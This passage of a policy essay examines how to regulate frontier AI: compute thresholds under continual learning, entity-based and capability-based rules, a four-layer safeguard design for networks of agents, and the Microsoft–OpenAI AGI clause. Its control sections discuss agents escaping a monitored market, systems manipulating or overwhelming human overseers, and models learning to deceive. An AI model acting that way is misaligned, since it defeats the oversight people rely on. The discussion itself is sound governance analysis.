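The Illinois Act counts compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes that "the developer applies". This clearly covers an update that the developer trains and sends to every robot, but it is less clear whether it covers what one robot learns in a customer's kitchen. If a thousand robots each learn separately with 10^21 FLOP a month, together they use 10^24 a month, but no single copy comes near any threshold. EU law is also ambiguous. The AI Act's preamble describes training compute as computation that improves a model before deployment, while the Commission's guidelines treat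 a provider's later development as part of the same model's lifecycle.

Regulators could avoid these questions by counting all the computation a model ever uses, but this would cover some models only because they are widely used. A network with 100 billion weights needs roughly 2 × 10^11 operations to produce one token, so it would reach 10^25 operations after producing 50 trillion tokens, even with no further training.

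### Testing a model that keeps changing

A test before release is informative about later use because customers get the same weights that the testers examined, and those weights stay the same afterwards. Such a test has never been a complete guarantee, because a model's performance also depends on its tools and on what it can remember, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

If a model's weights change every night, its test results gradually go out of date. The model can forget safe habits as well as skills. For example, a robot might learn to grip jars more firmly and gradually lose its training to be gentle with people. Keeping the weights fixed and letting the robot write notes would avoid that problem, but notes can also change its behaviour, and they would not show up in a count of training compute.

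Separate copies are harder to test because they can change in different ways. If 1% of a company's robots had lost an important safeguard, a random check of 100 robots would have a 63% chance of including at least one faulty robot. The company would have to check about 300 for a 95% chance, and repeat the check as the robots kept learning.

The Illinois Act requires a new report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" frontier model, but large developers describe in their own risk plans how they decide what is substantial. A developer that updated its model every night and compared each version with the previous one might never find a substantial change, even if the model was very different after a year. Comparing each version with the last one that testers examined would solve this problem.

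Under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which do not yet apply, a provider can describe in advance how a system will change as it learns, and changes within that description do not trigger a new assessment. This should work for a robot that learns the layout of a house, but it would work badly for an agent whose purpose is to learn jobs that nobody anticipated. For now, a company that retrains its model every few months, tests it and freezes it again fits the rules much better than one whose model learns continuously.

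### Regulating the developer

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes deciding which developers to regulate by the size of their AI work. Its sample law would cover anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development aimed at broadly capable AI.

They give several reasons not to rely on training compute. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, beat many leading models at mathematics and programming, but its training almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP. Models like it perform better when they have more time to think about a question, which training compute doesn't measure. Regulators would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs and the computation used to make artificial training data. If a model above the threshold discovered a better network design, they would have to decide whether a smaller model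 with that design should count too. States could decide these questions differently.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that some risks come from a company's conduct rather than a model's properties. A company might let a rival government steal the secret of a powerful training method, or fail to notice that an employee was sabotaging its safety systems. They compare AI with banking, where a firm's conduct can make a safe product dangerous overnight, whereas a drug seldom becomes riskier because of what its manufacturer does after it leaves the factory. A model that learns after release is more like a bank's product than a drug in this respect.

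Under their approach, a developer would regularly report any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in its systems, and would report major decisions as they arose. This would help with oversight of continual learning, because nobody would need to decide whether last month's update had produced a new model. It would also help when one large company combines several models, because the company would be covered whether regulators counted one model or five.

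Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. The first is that a company might divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit, but courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one. The Illinois Act does something similar by adding affiliates' revenue to the developer's. The second, which worries them more, is that dangerous abilities could spread to many smaller developers. They think the largest developers would still need special rules in that case, but admit they have no very good answer for the rest.

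The second objection is especially serious if the convergence or patchwork view is right. A start-up might spend $40 million combining models that other companies had made, and nobody in a network of agents would need to spend anything close to $1 billion. The sample law also covers only research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing broad abilities. A robotics company might not be trying to build a general intelligence, so whether the law covered its work would depend on the word "foreseeable". Its lawyers could argue that nobody foresaw the result, and on the patchwork view they might be right.

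A trigger based on spending closes the gap for laboratories with large budgets and no revenue. Lawmakers could also combine the approaches, for example by covering all of a developer's activities once it has trained one model above 10^26 FLOP. The state laws already do this partly, since auditors in Illinois check whether a company follows its own safety procedures, which they can do even if the model changes between audits. An article in Lawfare proposes an industry body, supervised by a government agency, whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers. Such a body could also set common rules for how developers' agents deal with one another.

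### Rules based on capabilities or uses

A rule based on capabilities would apply to any system that can do a dangerous thing, however engineers built it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have a federal AI centre develop and update a capability-based definition. It notes that the EU already defines the most powerful models by comparing them with the most advanced ones. In principle, a capability test could cover a whole robot or a group of agents as easily as a single model.

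Someone still has to choose the test and the conditions. A threshold of 80% on ARC-AGI-3 would have covered GPT-6 Astra with only one of the two sets of software. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that dangerous abilities can appear during training, before anyone has measured them, and that researchers disagree about which measurements would be alarming. They also worry that developers would avoid looking for dangerous abilities if finding one brought new duties. Outside testing would reduce this problem, though the testers need the developers' help to examine the strongest models.

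Rules based on use apply however general a system is. Such a rule could require a hospital to check any system that recommends a dose, whether the recommendation came from one model or ten agents. But these rules can cover too many people. HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI decisions affecting access to jobs and services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a small firm advertising a vacancy on social media might have needed an assessment, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

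Use-based rules also come too late for some risks. If a model has learned to deceive people during training, a hospital using it is unlikely to notice and could hardly fix the problem if it did. General systems will also have uses that lawmakers did not think of. These rules seem best for familiar dangers such as a wrong dose or a robot arm striking someone, which can happen however general the system is.

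### Four layers for a network of agents

Tomašev and colleagues designed their safeguards for patchwork AGI, the case the other proposals handle worst. They propose four layers of protection because they assume each will sometimes fail.

The market's design is the most developed layer. Agents would trade inside a controlled environment, with monitored connections to the internet, banks and other outside systems. Each agent, including those created by other agents, would have an unforgeable identity tied to a legal owner. Before an important job, an agent would put down a deposit, which it would lose if it behaved maliciously or negligently. Automatic "circuit breakers" would slow or stop activity if, for example, the number of transactions suddenly soared. The market could also charge agents for harm they cause others, such as filling a shared database with duplicates that make searches slower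 and less accurate.

The next layer sets minimum standards for individual agents. An agent would have to resist attacks and malicious instructions, and authorised people would have to be able to stop it. Stopping an agent is harder than switching off a program, because it may already have passed parts of its job to other agents. The market would therefore have to track every task an agent delegates.

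Monitoring is meant to find problems that the rules do not cover. Trained overseers would watch risk indicators and have the authority to intervene, and software would scan for the signs of patchwork AGI described earlier. The last layer is regulation, which includes legal responsibility for harm that many agents cause together, insurance priced by risk, limits on the accumulation of computing power, and international standards.

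Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because messages between agents are easier to observe than a model's internal calculations are to interpret. This is plausible inside a market that records everything, and tying each agent to an owner would fill much of the gap in current law. But the market is useful because it affects the outside world, and every connection to that world is a possible way for agents to get out of the market. Safer agents may also be slower and more expensive, so customers could prefer less safe ones unless safety certificates were worth paying for.

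Human checks would soon become impractical. If agents in the market took a million important actions a day and each check lasted 30 seconds, checking them all would take more than 1,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a capable system could overwhelm or manipulate its human overseers.

The benefit of four layers depends on how independent their failures are. If each misses 10% of dangerous events and the failures are independent, all four miss one event in 10,000. If 2% of dangerous events get past all four because of a shared weakness, the failure rate is at least 200 times higher. Shared weaknesses are likely if the agents, the AI systems that judge their work and the monitoring software all run on copies of one model. Developers would have little reason to keep their agents inside the market unless the law required it, so the other layers depend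 heavily on the regulatory layer.

### Why a few developers may still be the right target

Large training runs need so many chips and so much electricity that they are hard to hide. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* makes the case for compute thresholds on the grounds that computation is fairly easy to measure, that it correlates strongly with ability for a given type of model, and that a high threshold exempts small developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that only five to ten American companies work at the frontier, a manageable number for a regulator.

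A rough calculation shows how much the threshold limits the number of companies covered. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, training with 10^27 FLOP would cost about $1.4 billion, which only very rich companies could afford. Each of the robot's five models would cost about $7 million to train, so many start-ups could afford all five.

The concentration of AI development in a few companies could help regulators even if the patchwork view is right. Thousands of companies might offer agents that run on models from a handful of developers. Requiring those developers, for example, to test how their models behave in groups would improve most of the agents in the network. Models that answer difficult questions by thinking for longer also need large data centres, and the same developers own or rent many of them.

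*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains what regulators would lose if initial training stopped being the main source of progress. They have been able to see who is buying chips and roughly predict what a larger model will do. Those advantages shrink as more ability comes from later training, longer reasoning or combining models. CSET's qualification that the correlation holds only for a given type of model also matters on the convergence view.

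Large developers still seem the best place to start regulating, because they make the most capable single models and supply many of the agents. Rules for these developers would do less to control a general system assembled from cheap parts by a company that falls outside the regulatory thresholds.

### A contract that treated AGI as an event

Microsoft and OpenAI tried to make rights and payments depend on the arrival of AGI, which lawmakers have mostly avoided doing. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison traces the idea to 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. OpenAI's charter defined AGI in economic terms, which gave the companies no precise way to tell when the licence should end. A $100 billion profit test was more precise, but it measured business success rather than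 what the technology could do.

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights until AGI, and OpenAI would continue to share its revenue until then. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last through 2032 and include models developed after AGI.

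The panel could decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI, but only after OpenAI declared that it had, and the announcement included no test for the panel to apply. If OpenAI earned $50 billion a year and paid Microsoft 20% of it, each year's delay in verifying AGI would cost OpenAI $10 billion. OpenAI would therefore have had a reason to prefer a lower standard than Microsoft would.

The clause also relied on the assumption that OpenAI would build AGI itself and could declare it. That assumption fits the one-method view, and it also fits the convergence view if OpenAI combined the parts itself. If AGI emerged from a network of agents belonging to twenty companies, OpenAI might have no AGI of its own to declare, and the payments would continue.

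The latest terms, from 27 April 2026, replace the event with fixed dates. According to Microsoft (2026), its licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue. The announcement does not mention the panel. Willison infers from the phrase about progress that the AGI clause no longer applies, and notes that The Verge concluded the same. That seems likely, though the companies have published only a summary of the contract.

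The sums have grown since then. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) reports that Microsoft earned $10 billion from its agreements with OpenAI between July and September, although this includes cloud services as well as the revenue share. OpenAI's president claimed in September that AGI had arrived, but by then the revenue share no longer depended on whether it had.
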